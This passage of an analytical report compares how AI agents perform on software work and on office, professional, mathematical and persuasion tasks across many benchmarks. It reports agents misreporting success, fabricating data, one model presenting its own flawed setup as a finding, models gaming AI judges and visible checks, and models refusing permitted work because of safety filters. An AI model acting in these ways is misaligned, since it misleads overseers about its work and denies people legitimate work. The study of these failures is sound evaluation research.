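Ivanov and colleagues attribute the agent's overconfidence to a gap in its feedback. Odoo rejects malformed requests but doesn't check them against the company's policies, so buying from the wrong country or scheduling work too early usually raises no error. They therefore suspect that training on code, with its clear signals from tests and error messages, teaches a model to treat a task as done once the code runs.

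The case study doesn't establish that training is the cause, because every model in it was heavily trained on code. Reinforcement learning on software also usually rewards a repair for passing hidden tests, not just for running. A model might still learn to stop as soon as the checks it can see have passed, and a company's database has no tests that would catch a bad decision.

Some explanations have nothing to do with code. The agent may lose track of requirements during long tasks, as Ritchie and colleagues' original model did in both office work and software. Wang and colleagues suspect that agents fabricate data because training rewards them for producing an output and doesn't check how they got it, which could happen in any subject.

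A three-copy experiment like the one for bookkeeping could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would give the untrained, software-trained and business-trained copies the same work in Odoo, and compare how often each claimed success on tasks that all three had failed. Counting every failure would put the better copies at a disadvantage, because their remaining mistakes would be harder to notice. If all three failed the same 50 tasks, and the untrained copy claimed success on 25 of them and the software-trained copy on 45, training on code would be a likely cause. If both claimed success on 45, the overconfidence would have been there before the training.

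Two other tests would need no training. In the first, researchers would make Odoo reject any order that breaks a stated policy and return an error message. A large improvement would confirm that missing feedback matters, regardless of how the model was trained. In the second, they would leave Odoo unchanged and tell the agent to write a check for each policy before finishing. If that helped just as much, it would mean the agent can already check its own decisions but doesn't do so unless told. Neither Odoo study includes these tests.

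### Where code helps and where it doesn't

Wang and colleagues sort work into three levels by how easily a program can do it. The table adapts their levels and adds work that programs can't do.

| How well code reaches it | Kind of work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Well | Cleaning spreadsheets, matching invoices, searching thousands of files | The steps are exact, and a script handles 10,000 rows as easily as ten |
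| Well | Simple orders and invoices in business software | Scripts can read and change the records directly |
| Poorly | Orders with many interacting rules | The software accepts decisions that break the rules |
| Poorly | Logos, slides and page layouts | Code can place the shapes, but the agent has to look at the result to judge it |
| Poorly | Scanned bills and photographs | A script depends on image recognition, which may misread them |
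| Poorly | Programs that offer only windows and buttons | The agent has to click, or find a way around the interface |
| Not at all | Negotiation and persuasion | Code can send a message but can't make it convincing |
| Not at all | Decisions based on knowledge that nobody has written down | A script has nothing to read |

Rana and Ivanov left negotiation and unwritten managerial judgment out of their tasks because no one can tell from the final state of a database whether an agent handled them well. A language model might still negotiate well by email, but its coding skill would contribute little.

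Most jobs combine several of these kinds of work, and a single step that code can't handle may block the rest. In one data-analysis task, Manus got stuck looking for files in an online drive. After a person collected the files, Manus did the analysis correctly, and the two together finished 68.7 percent faster than a person working alone.

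## Results on office and professional tasks

Most office projects mix steps that code can handle with steps that it can't, so several groups now give agents whole projects and judge the finished work. The results vary widely. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in about 85 percent of comparisons on one benchmark, while Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on only 3 percent of the tasks in another. Much of that difference comes from the tests' design and grading, so comparing an office score from one benchmark with a coding score from another would be misleading. A few benchmarks cover both software and other fields, which allows a more direct comparison.

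### The main benchmarks

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience adapted GDPval's tasks from their own work. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives a legal brief and a nursing care plan as examples. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, in *GDPval*, showed experts a model's work and a professional's without saying which was which. The score is the share of comparisons in which the expert judged the model's work at least as good as the professional's, so a score near 50 percent means rough parity.

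The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, worth $600 each on average, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and web apps. Human evaluators compare each AI agent's result with a professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

In Agents' Last Exam, by contrast, a program grades the files the agent leaves behind. Berkeley researchers worked with more than 250 experts to build it from projects the experts had already delivered (Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam*, 2026). Yiyou Sun, one of its creators, said the team wanted to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027 (PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*). *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses a program for grading. Its 100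 tasks are the kind of requests for documents, slides and spreadsheets that a company might give an intern.

AA-Briefcase and GDPx put the agent in a simulated workplace full of files. GDPx, which SemiAnalysis launched in November 2026, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design and software engineering.

The remaining two papers are narrower. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) had agents build financial models in spreadsheets, for example to value a buyout of the games company Electronic Arts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested agents on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, from designing graphics to planning research.

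| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Time a person needs | Grading | Best reported scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations | 7 hours on average | Experts compare two submissions | 47.6% wins or ties at launch in September 2025, 84.9% for GPT-5.5 |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers' projects | Several days | Human evaluators | 2.5% of projects in October 2025, 16.1% in July 2026 |
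| Agents' Last Exam | Experts' delivered projects | Days | Programs | 25 to 26% of tasks in June 2026, with an average of 2.6% on the hardest tier |
| AA-Briefcase | Imitation office projects | Weeks | Rubric and pairwise comparison | 3% of tasks with every criterion met in June 2026 |
| GDPx | 14 specialist data companies | Agents get up to 8 hours | Pass-or-fail or continuous, depending on the field | 12.0% in November 2026 |
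| FrontierFinance | Finance professionals | 18.3 hours on average | Experts with a rubric | 70.9% of the points, compared with 77.2% for human experts |
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | Office workers' requests | 2.3 hours on average | Programs | 17.9, compared with 27.8 for people |
| Epoch AI's own work | Staff tasks | – | The standard Epoch applies to its staff | 65% of criteria in October 2026 |

The 2.6 percent for Agents' Last Exam is an average across agents on the hardest tier, so the best agent probably scored higher. OpenAI, the model's developer, reported the 84.9 percent on GDPval in *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

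### Why the scores range from near parity to near zero

GDPval gives the agent everything it needs in the prompt and attached files. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that people often have to work out what a task is about before they can start, and found that models did worse when the prompt contained less context. They also left out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or talking to colleagues.

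In AA-Briefcase, the agent has to assemble the context from thousands of messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data exports. The Decoder reports that weaker models miss relevant files or produce unusable results, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but overlook details that only emerge from combining several sources. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half the criteria. Under30CEO describes a similar finance task in GDPx, where the agent has to search roughly 2,000 files for the facts of a deal in which a fund is buying about 62 percent of a snack company for $880 million.

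Agents don't always struggle to find files. In FrontierFinance, they had to collect company filings from the internet, and the expert graders thought they did this well. But the instructions named the filings to use and listed every section the spreadsheet needed. Agents may be good at finding what they're told to look for but much worse at noticing that a remark in an old email changes the task.

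The scoring rule affects the results at least as much as the context does. Krumdick and colleagues published expert grades for each of ten tasks, so readers can compare how several rules score the same work.

| Rule | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the points | 70.9% | 61.8% | 77.2% |
| Spreadsheets worth repairing instead of rebuilding | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
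| Higher score than the human expert | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | – |
| Full marks | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-5.4 earned 92 percent as many points as the experts. It would score 30 percent under a rule like GDPval's and zero under a rule like AA-Briefcase's. The experts would also score zero under the second rule, because their best spreadsheet earned 88.6 percent of the points. GPT-5.4 took about an hour per task, while the experts took 18 hours, so even a draft that needs fixing might save a bank a good deal of time.

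A very low rate of full completion is therefore hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. On OmegaUse-OfficeVal, the best model scored 17.9, but people scored only 27.8 under the same rules, which deduct points for damage to the rest of a file. Zhou and colleagues tested only Chinese models, such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, so other frontier models might come closer to the human score or pass it. A human score on AA-Briefcase would show how much of the gap between 3 percent and 100 percent comes from the agents and how much from the strictness of the test.

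Partial scores can instead overstate how well agents perform. Agents met 65 percent of the criteria on Epoch AI's tasks, yet Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or sent back every submission if a staff member had produced it. They also warn that agents may have met the easier criteria first. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a small token budget that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

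Agents' performance also varies by file type. At GDPval's launch, GPT-5 did better on plain text, while Claude Opus 4.1 did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. Egregious formatting errors appeared in 86 percent of GPT-5's PowerPoint files, partly because it did not inspect its work. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to convert its files to images and check them, the figure fell to 64 percent, and its win rate in comparisons rose by about 5 percentage points.

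The Remote Labor Index requires far more visual work, including three-dimensional models and video. According to The Decoder, a ring designed by Claude Fable 5 was clearly better than earlier agents' rings but still looked unprofessional up close. The agents ran in coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, and could also control the screen and use more than 30 professional programs. They could work for up to 24 hours on each project, and a second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client might. A lack of tools is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures.

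Finally, some benchmark designers wanted their tasks to be hard. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes the difficulty of making tasks that current models solve less than 20 percent of the time, and its best score of 12 percent partly reflects that aim. GDPval's designers instead tried to represent each occupation's normal work. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. Removing solved tasks keeps a benchmark useful, but it also holds down the average score as agents improve.

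### How far AI judges can be trusted

Expert grading is extremely slow. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, and a comparison took more than an hour on average. Grading each model therefore took about 2,000 hours, or a working year. This gives evaluators a strong reason to use AI judges instead.

The Center for AI Safety tested whether an AI judge could replace its human evaluators on the Remote Labor Index and found that it couldn't. The judge ranked the models in the right order, but it put GPT-5.5's completion rate almost three times too high and Claude Opus 4.8's about two and a half times too high. To assess a building design, a judge has to open the file in the right program, inspect the geometry and decide whether a client would pay for it. Current agents operate professional software badly, so an AI judge misses many of the faults that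 an AI worker misses. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building, although its 3D model was flawed. A judge who looked only at the picture could easily have passed the project.

A simple model of the judge's mistakes fits both figures. Let p be the true share of projects that are good enough, and f the share of bad projects that the judge wrongly accepts. If the judge never rejects good work,

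judged rate = p + f · (1 − p)

People accepted 6.3 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 8.3 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's. With f at 13 percent, the judge would report about 18.5 and 20.2 percent, which are 2.9 and 2.4 times the true rates, so one error rate can account for both results. If this explanation is right, no fixed factor can correct an AI judge's scores, because the scores are most exaggerated when agents do badly. The same judge would multiply a true rate of 2.5 percent by six, but raise a true rate of 50 percent only to about 57.

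The model also explains why the judge ranked the agents correctly. If f is the same for every agent, a better agent always gets a higher judged rate. But an agent that is good at making bad work look finished could have a higher f. With true rates of 8 and 6 percent, the weaker agent would get the higher judged rate if the judge accepted 20 percent of its bad work and only 13 percent of the stronger agent's. Training against an AI judge could increase this risk, since models in the rubric experiments described earlier learned to raise their scores from the judge without improving.

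A detailed rubric helps but doesn't remove the bias. In FrontierFinance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded spreadsheets using tools to read them and look up company filings. Its scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.20 without their rubric and 0.62 with it. Even with the rubric, it consistently gave agents higher scores than the experts did. Krumdick and colleagues also found signs that it favoured its own work, so they left Sonnet 4.6 out of part of their analysis.

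OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval looks better, because it agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. But the agreement rate doesn't show whether the grader is biased. Its errors could be random, which would pull the win rate toward 50 percent, or they could systematically favor the model's work, which would inflate the win rate. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

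For benchmarks with AI judges, the ranking of models is therefore more reliable than the share of tasks they completed. Comparisons between fields need particular care because a judge that can run a program or read a contract may be unable to inspect a 3D model properly. It would then miss more faults in design work than in software, making design scores seem closer to software scores than they really are.

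Grading with programs avoids this leniency but narrows what can be tested. Zhou and colleagues removed subjective requirements that a program couldn't check reliably, and Agents' Last Exam doesn't accept open-ended tasks that have endless valid answers. High scores on either test wouldn't show how well agents do when quality is a matter of taste or judgment.

### Software and other fields in the same benchmark

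GDPval used the same kind of comparison for software developers as for the other 43 occupations it covered. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that, at GDPval's launch, experts usually preferred the work of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to a human's in software development. Claude also matched or outdid editors and people who manage government grants, and it came close to human performance in nearly every sector. It did especially well in retail, wholesale and government.

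These results suggest that software had an advantage, though not a huge one, when the agent received all the context. The evidence for any one occupation is thin because experts graded only five tasks from each. If the true success rate is 50 percent, the sampling error with five tasks is about 22 percentage points. Grading each task nine times makes the result for that task more reliable but doesn't make the five tasks more representative of the occupation. Transformer also notes that models did worse in many occupations where people build connections over time or have to guess what a client really wants.

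In the MIT survey, models answering without tools showed even less of an advantage in software, succeeding about as often in management as in computing.

GDPx shows a much wider gap. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Gemini 4 Carbon also narrowly led in software engineering. The overall score weights all 11 fields equally, so Claude Opus 5.5, which led overall at 12.0 percent despite scoring zero in law and finance, must have averaged 14.7 percent across the other nine.

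Most models kept the same harness across fields, since each ran in its own developer's tool where possible. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 used Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra used Codex. But menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* points out that some fields use pass-or-fail grading and others award a continuous score, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

The tasks also came from different companies, with Chakra writing the legal ones and Datacurve the software ones, according to SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*. If Chakra's lawyers aimed for harder tasks, agents would score lower on law even if they were equally good at both. Tamindir reports that the suppliers also sell training data to AI companies, so they can profit from tasks that expose agents' weaknesses.

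Another problem is that each field has few tasks, about 19 on average (206 tasks in 11 fields). A model with a true success rate of 15 percent on legal tasks would fail all 19 about one time in twenty. One model could therefore score zero by chance, though it is less likely that every model did. Agents seem to be very poor at these legal and financial tasks, but the results can't show how much worse they are in general at law than at software.

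Because of safety filters, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra sometimes refused work in three of the other fields: cybersecurity, biology and alignment. GPT-6 Astra ranks first overall when those fields are excluded. A low score in biology may therefore reflect a developer's restrictions rather than its model's ability.

Epoch AI's test is the most consistent of these comparisons in that it applied a single employer's standards. Agents did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Given many examples of Epoch's house style, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic with too much information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart. But the stronger areas included data analysis as well as coding, and Epoch's software tasks may have had clearer instructions than its design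 tasks.

Software is among agents' stronger fields in all of these comparisons, but the size of its lead varies. It is also unclear from them whether the same models lead in every field. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that one model came first in all six of Artificial Analysis' professional indices, which cover finance, law, healthcare, strategy, engineering and economics. One would expect this result if models differed mainly in a general ability.

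On GDPx, different models led in different fields. Claude Opus 5.5 came first in quantitative trading, chip design and hardware design, GPT-6 Astra in materials science and AI research, and Gemini 4 Carbon in biology and software. Some of these leads may be due to chance, because with about 19 tasks per field, one extra success raises a score by roughly five points under pass-or-fail grading. Kan and colleagues also found that models from the same family sometimes had very similar strengths and weaknesses, which chance alone would be less likely to produce. This pattern fits the view that developers' choices about training data shape what their models are good at, though related models may also share abilities for other reasons.

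### Whether other work is catching up

The best score on GDPval rose from 47.6 to 84.9 percent between its launch and GPT-5.5, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 16.1 percent over a similar period. Comparing these gains in percentage points (37 and 14) exaggerates the difference, because scores near zero rise slowly at first even if agents are improving steadily. The change in log odds, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate, is a fairer measure. By that measure, the Remote Labor Index gain is slightly larger.

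The software row in the table below uses METR's time-horizon formula, assuming a slope of 0.6 for each doubling and a horizon that doubles every three to four months.

| Measure | Change in success rate | Period | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, OpenAI's models | About 10% to 35% | The year before launch | 1.6 |
| GDPval, best model | 47.6% to 84.9% | Less than nine months | 1.8 |
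| Remote Labor Index, best model | 2.5% to 16.1% | October 2025 to July 2026 | 2.0 |
| METR's software tasks of a fixed length | Depends on the length | Nine months | About 1.4 to 1.8 |

On this rough measure, office and freelance scores have improved about as fast as software scores, or perhaps slightly faster. METR found a similar pattern in several other fields in 2025. Scores on other work would have to improve clearly faster to catch up with software, and the figures aren't precise enough to show that they have.

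The freelance figure is the most uncertain. The dates come from Import AI (2026), and the first score represents only six accepted projects. If the best agent had completed ten instead, the change in log odds would have been 1.5 rather than 2.0. Claude Fable 5's score covers only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was finished. If the model had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6 percent, still far above Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3 percent.

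Better harnesses also contributed. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* suggests that the first tests of the Remote Labor Index understated what the models could do. However, the best scores were still below 5 percent after the evaluators improved their methods, so the later jump probably came more from newer models, unless the critic and other additions made an unusually large difference.

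Agents' Last Exam shows how much the harness, the software around the model, can matter. In one harness, OpenClaw, replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 raised the share of tasks passed from 20.5 to 21.1 percent. GPT-5.5 passed between 19.1 and 25.0 percent, depending on which of five harnesses it used. Snorkel AI lists a higher average score for one harness, Ale Claw, than for Codex, even though Codex completed more tasks. An improvement between two launch announcements could therefore come from a better harness or a different scoring method.

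The rise in GDPval scores may reflect direct training on professional tasks rather than transfer from coding. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks in September 2025, and developers now quote the benchmark when they release models, so they have had material to train on and a reason to use it. The rise also didn't follow coding progress closely. GPT-5.3-Codex improved on command-line tasks but not on GDPval, where GPT-5.5 scored 14 points higher.

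GDPval may soon be unable to measure further progress. At launch, two experts agreed on about 71 percent of comparisons, which is the rate expected if they can only pick a winner and each picks the better submission 82 percent of the time. At that accuracy, a model slightly better than the professional on every task would win only about 82 percent of comparisons. This limit isn't strict, because experts would make fewer mistakes if the model's lead were large, and ties also count in its favour. But GPT-5.5 scores 84.9 percent, so a slower rise from here wouldn't necessarily mean office skills had stopped improving.

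Scores on the Remote Labor Index have much more room to rise. If the log odds of the top score kept rising at their recent pace, the best agent would complete half the projects by about February 2027. At the slowest of the software rates in the table, the best agent would reach that level in the middle of that year. Two scores are a weak basis for a forecast, and the remaining projects may be harder than the ones agents have already completed.

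## Whether the dividing line is software or ease of checking

Software work differs from most office work in its subject, and it is also easier to check. When an agent repairs a program but fails to revise a contract, either difference could be the reason. Cases that separate the two are more informative, such as software work that is hard to check, or work in other subjects with answers that a program can check.

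A task is easy to check if its instructions define a correct result and a quick test can confirm it. It is hard to check if the agent has to find out what people want, or if someone has to judge how good the result is. If performance depends mainly on the subject, agents should do well on both kinds of software task and worse on other work. If it depends mainly on ease of checking, they should do well on easily checked tasks in any subject and badly on the rest, including hard-to-check software tasks. The amount of training data could also matter, and programming in rarely used languages gives some evidence about that.

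### Software with clear and unclear requirements

Agents do very well on software with clear requirements, even when the code is private. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes SnowPR, a test that the data company built from 65 changes its engineers made. Nearly all come from a codebase with 17 million lines of code, not counting tests. For each task, the agent receives written requirements and a copy of the codebase as it stood before the engineers' work, and its solution must pass hidden tests. The best agent solved 62 of the 65 tasks in at least one of three attempts. It ran in Snowflake's own harness, so the company had an interest in the result, but the test suites leave little room for generous grading.

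Results are much worse when the agent has to discover the requirements. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) presents 101 development assignments, each set in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a short handoff note and has to recover the rest from colleagues and workplace records, some of which conflict. The note averages about 200 words, about six colleagues hold the important requirements, and the agent has eight hours (Cornelißen, 2026, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*). The reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code on average, across 60 files.

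| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

Strict scoring explains much of the gap between the two columns. Claude Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as finished, roughly eight per assignment, and 255 of them failed their tests. If each of eight requirements had an independent 69 percent chance of passing, all eight would pass in about 5 percent of assignments, close to the 7 percent that Opus completed.

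The researchers also gave two models the full requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra then passed about 79 percent of the tests but still completed only eight assignments. Missing information therefore explains some of the failed tests, but something else also kept the agent from finishing. With so few completed assignments, chance could hide a real improvement of several percentage points.

Opus sent 93 percent of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64 percent of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56 percent involved a requirement the agent knew. These are failures to keep track of the work, like those Yuan et al. found in long desktop workflows. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played all the colleagues, and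 real ones might have answered more helpfully or reminded the agent.

Agents have difficulty checking their own work on SWE-CoWork, but its evaluators can grade the finished code automatically. A developer could therefore train a model on such assignments much as it does on ordinary repairs. Someone who thinks coding advanced because programs can grade it could accept these low scores and still expect them to rise quickly after such training.

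In 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR found an earlier version of the same weakness when they scored METR's longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including whether resources are limited, whether the problem is novel and whether the environment changes during the work. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. Failed runs also suggested that agents struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information. But success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, which suggests that messiness delays progress without stopping it. All these tasks were scored automatically, so the analysis covers how messy conditions affect an agent but not what happens when developers can't grade the work.

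Two newer benchmarks withhold information that a programmer usually gets. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), agents must find a bug by using the software, with no report describing it. The best of 15 agents passed 59.0 percent of 200 tasks. The agents rarely broke features that already worked, and nearly all their failures came from the bug they were supposed to find. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents build other agents and can test them on visible examples before evaluators try them on new ones. The strongest builder averaged only 19.1 points when building new agents and 31.6 when editing existing ones. Builders often fitted their work to the visible examples, and a check that covers only part of the requirement can mislead an agent into stopping early.

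### Engineering judgment

Surge AI's *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) is harder to grade automatically than any of these. Senior engineers wrote its 60 requests, which are of the kind they receive at work, such as "Make this faster". L7 is a grade for staff engineers, who are expected to notice what a request leaves out. Each task has a hidden rubric, and a model grades the attempt by reading the agent's transcript, running its code and examining its final report. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the two most serious categories.

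In one task, the user asks for a spelling correction in a configuration file. Deploying this trivial change could replace a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, so the agent should warn the user. In another task, a user of a charity app asks for a way to split donations between organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built one, and all 267 of its tests passed, but the app already had that feature and Opus had come across the code for it. The work would still have passed a test suite written for the new feature.

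Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2 percent of attempts, and 13 of the 19 models passed less than 19 percent. These failures can't all be attributed to poor judgment, because the number of criteria also lowers the pass rate. The benchmark has 374 criteria that can fail an attempt, or about six per task. An agent that met each one with an independent probability of 90 percent would pass about half its attempts. If it were graded only on the 171 criteria that concern whether the code works, or about three per task, it would pass about three quarters. Adding the other criteria would therefore lower its pass rate even if it found judgment no harder than correctness. The leaderboard gives only one pass rate per model, so it doesn't show which criteria agents failed.

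The tasks were also chosen to be difficult, since each began with a frontier model's failure. A direct comparison with SnowPR is therefore unfair. Comparing models on the same tasks is more informative, and Fable 5.2's pass rate was 20 points higher than Fable 5.1's. Agents can evidently improve at software work that test suites don't fully cover, though some of the gain might have come from better code.

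Hard-to-check work can still be judged consistently. On five tasks, two software engineers agreed on 85 percent of the verdicts on individual criteria, and three model graders agreed with one of the engineers 85 to 86 percent of the time. Both engineers saw the models' verdict first whenever the models were unanimous, which probably raised the agreement. Even so, a careful rubric seems to make much of an engineer's judgment gradable, though an expert has to take the time to write it.

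### Mathematics and persuasion

Research mathematics is a good example of easily checked work outside software. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of very hard problems with definite answers, so a program can check a model's answers. The best score was about 5 percent when the set came out in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

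Between those dates, Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. But even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5 percent would mean solving only about 9 percent of the sound ones. Rising from 9 to 97.6 percent is a gain of about 6 in log odds. At the rate implied by METR's time horizons, success on software tasks of a fixed length would gain between 2.2 and 2.8 over the same 14 months. The comparison is rough, because scores rise faster on a set of problems that are all about equally difficult. Still, these figures give little support to the claim that AI has been improving faster at software than at everything else.

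Mathematics offers AI agents other advantages besides ease of checking, so results there can't isolate the effect of checking. Mathematicians publish their proofs, so models have a lot to learn from, and an agent can write code to test a conjecture on examples. A mathematics problem also states everything the solver needs to know, which an office project rarely does.

Persuasion is not a software task, and a program can't grade it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Writing and running code contributes very little to persuasion, so instrumental transfer can't explain these results.

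This result counts against the claim that models excel only where a program can check the answer. It is still consistent with the weaker claim that models excel where results are fairly easy to check, because researchers can measure persuasion by asking people's opinions before and after a conversation or by counting donations. That is harder than running a test suite but much easier than waiting years to see whether a strategy worked. Persuasion also has a vast written record of speeches, advertisements and arguments. A conversation with a stranger is also short, and doesn't involve searching company files or handling requirements that change over several hours.

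The table puts these results together with the office test on which Claude Fable 5 completed 3 percent of tasks.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Software** | SnowPR: 62 of 65 tasks solved in three attempts | SWE-CoWork: 8 of 101 assignments completed; sudo L7: 52.2% of attempts passed |
| **Not software** | FrontierMath Tier 4: about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months | Persuasion: better than champion debaters; AA-Briefcase: 3% of tasks completed |

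Agents do well in both cells of the left column, and the subject makes little difference there, as the ease-of-checking explanation predicts. The right column fits that explanation less well, because its two results outside software are at opposite extremes even though a program can't fully grade either kind of work. Something besides subject and ease of checking must explain the difference between results on persuasive conversations and on office projects that take weeks.

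### Programming industrial robots

If coding agents depend mainly on abundant data, they should struggle with languages that few people use. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) studied four engineers at AKE Technologies, a company that programs robots in ABB RAPID, a language specific to one manufacturer. On two days eight weeks apart, the engineers did realistic tasks, such as reversing a robot's path or programming it to stack batteries, with and without an agent.

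The engineers finished 4 of 21 tasks in time with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. They did as well or better with the agent only when they had to write many similar movement routines from a list of positions.

The study offers several possible reasons besides a lack of training data. The company's customers don't allow their code on outside servers, so the researchers connected Claude Code to GPT-OSS 120B, an open model small enough to run on the company's own machine. A frontier model might have done much better. The engineers were new to agents and delegated even adding a comma. This led to long conversations in which the agent lost correct intermediate versions. One engineer missed the second day, and the manager who rated the solutions knew which ones had involved AI.

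The results also cast some doubt on whether unfamiliarity with the language was the main problem. In the researchers' earlier work, an older general model could already make small changes to RAPID code. Before the second day, they gave the agent the language's reference manual. Five of its 8 solutions then followed the company's programming standards, up from 2 of 10, but the engineers finished only one of nine tasks using the agent. The manual helped with style but apparently did little to improve the robot's movements.

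Checking the agent's work may have been a bigger obstacle, because engineers judge a robot program by watching the robot move in a simulator, and the agent could see only the code. In related work that Fares and Herbold describe, researchers connected language models to compilers and other automatic checkers for industrial control programs, and the share of programs that compiled rose from 47 to 72 percent. A program that compiles can still move a robot incorrectly, but the gain suggests that feedback can partly make up for scarce data.

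Neither study changes the amount of training data while keeping everything else the same, and SnowPR doesn't either. Its code is private, but most of it is in Java and C++, which are well represented in training data. The effect of the amount of data therefore remains uncertain, even within software.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's estimates of how often agents complete research tasks without help cover many kinds of work within one company. They include figures for monitoring training runs, launching them, and writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports two more figures.

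| Kind of task | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Among broader categories, communication had a success rate of 69 percent, analysis 58 percent and research infrastructure 43 percent, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. These figures fit neither explanation well. Agents did worst at writing code, where the software explanation predicts they should do best. Inference code should also be fairly easy to check, because a program can measure its speed and compare its output with the old version's, yet agents had a far higher success rate at communication, which is much harder to score.

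One possible explanation is that the tasks differ in length and difficulty. Watching a training run for problems may take little skill most of the time, while changing a large system that serves millions of people can break it in many ways. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Ease of checking could also distort the measured success rates. Suppose agents do 60 percent of both coding and communication tasks properly, and their colleagues notice every faulty program but only half of the faulty summaries. The apparent success rate would be 60 percent for coding and 80 percent for communication. If OpenAI's estimates depend on whether someone objected or stepped in, as a measure of unaided success might, agents will look better at work whose faults are harder to see.

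Agents also succeeded less often on longer tasks. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. These are gains of about 1.0 and 1.3 in log odds. METR's horizons imply gains of 1.1 to 1.4 over seven months, so agents seem to have improved about as fast at OpenAI's messier tasks as at METR's tidy ones, though from a lower level. This agrees with what Kwa and colleagues found in 2025.

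OpenAI measured its own agents working for its own staff, and outsiders can't inspect the tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the figures don't isolate improvements in ability. The true improvement was smaller than the figures suggest if researchers increasingly chose tasks that suited the agents, and larger if they moved to harder tasks. The breakdown by task type covers 1 August to 18 October, and some of the differences between types may come from which tasks people chose to delegate during those weeks.

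### Which explanation survives

In these cases, agents did well on some tasks outside software and poorly on some within it. Models reached near-perfect scores on very hard mathematics and outperformed experts at persuasion, while results within software ranged from nearly all tasks solved to fewer than one in twelve.

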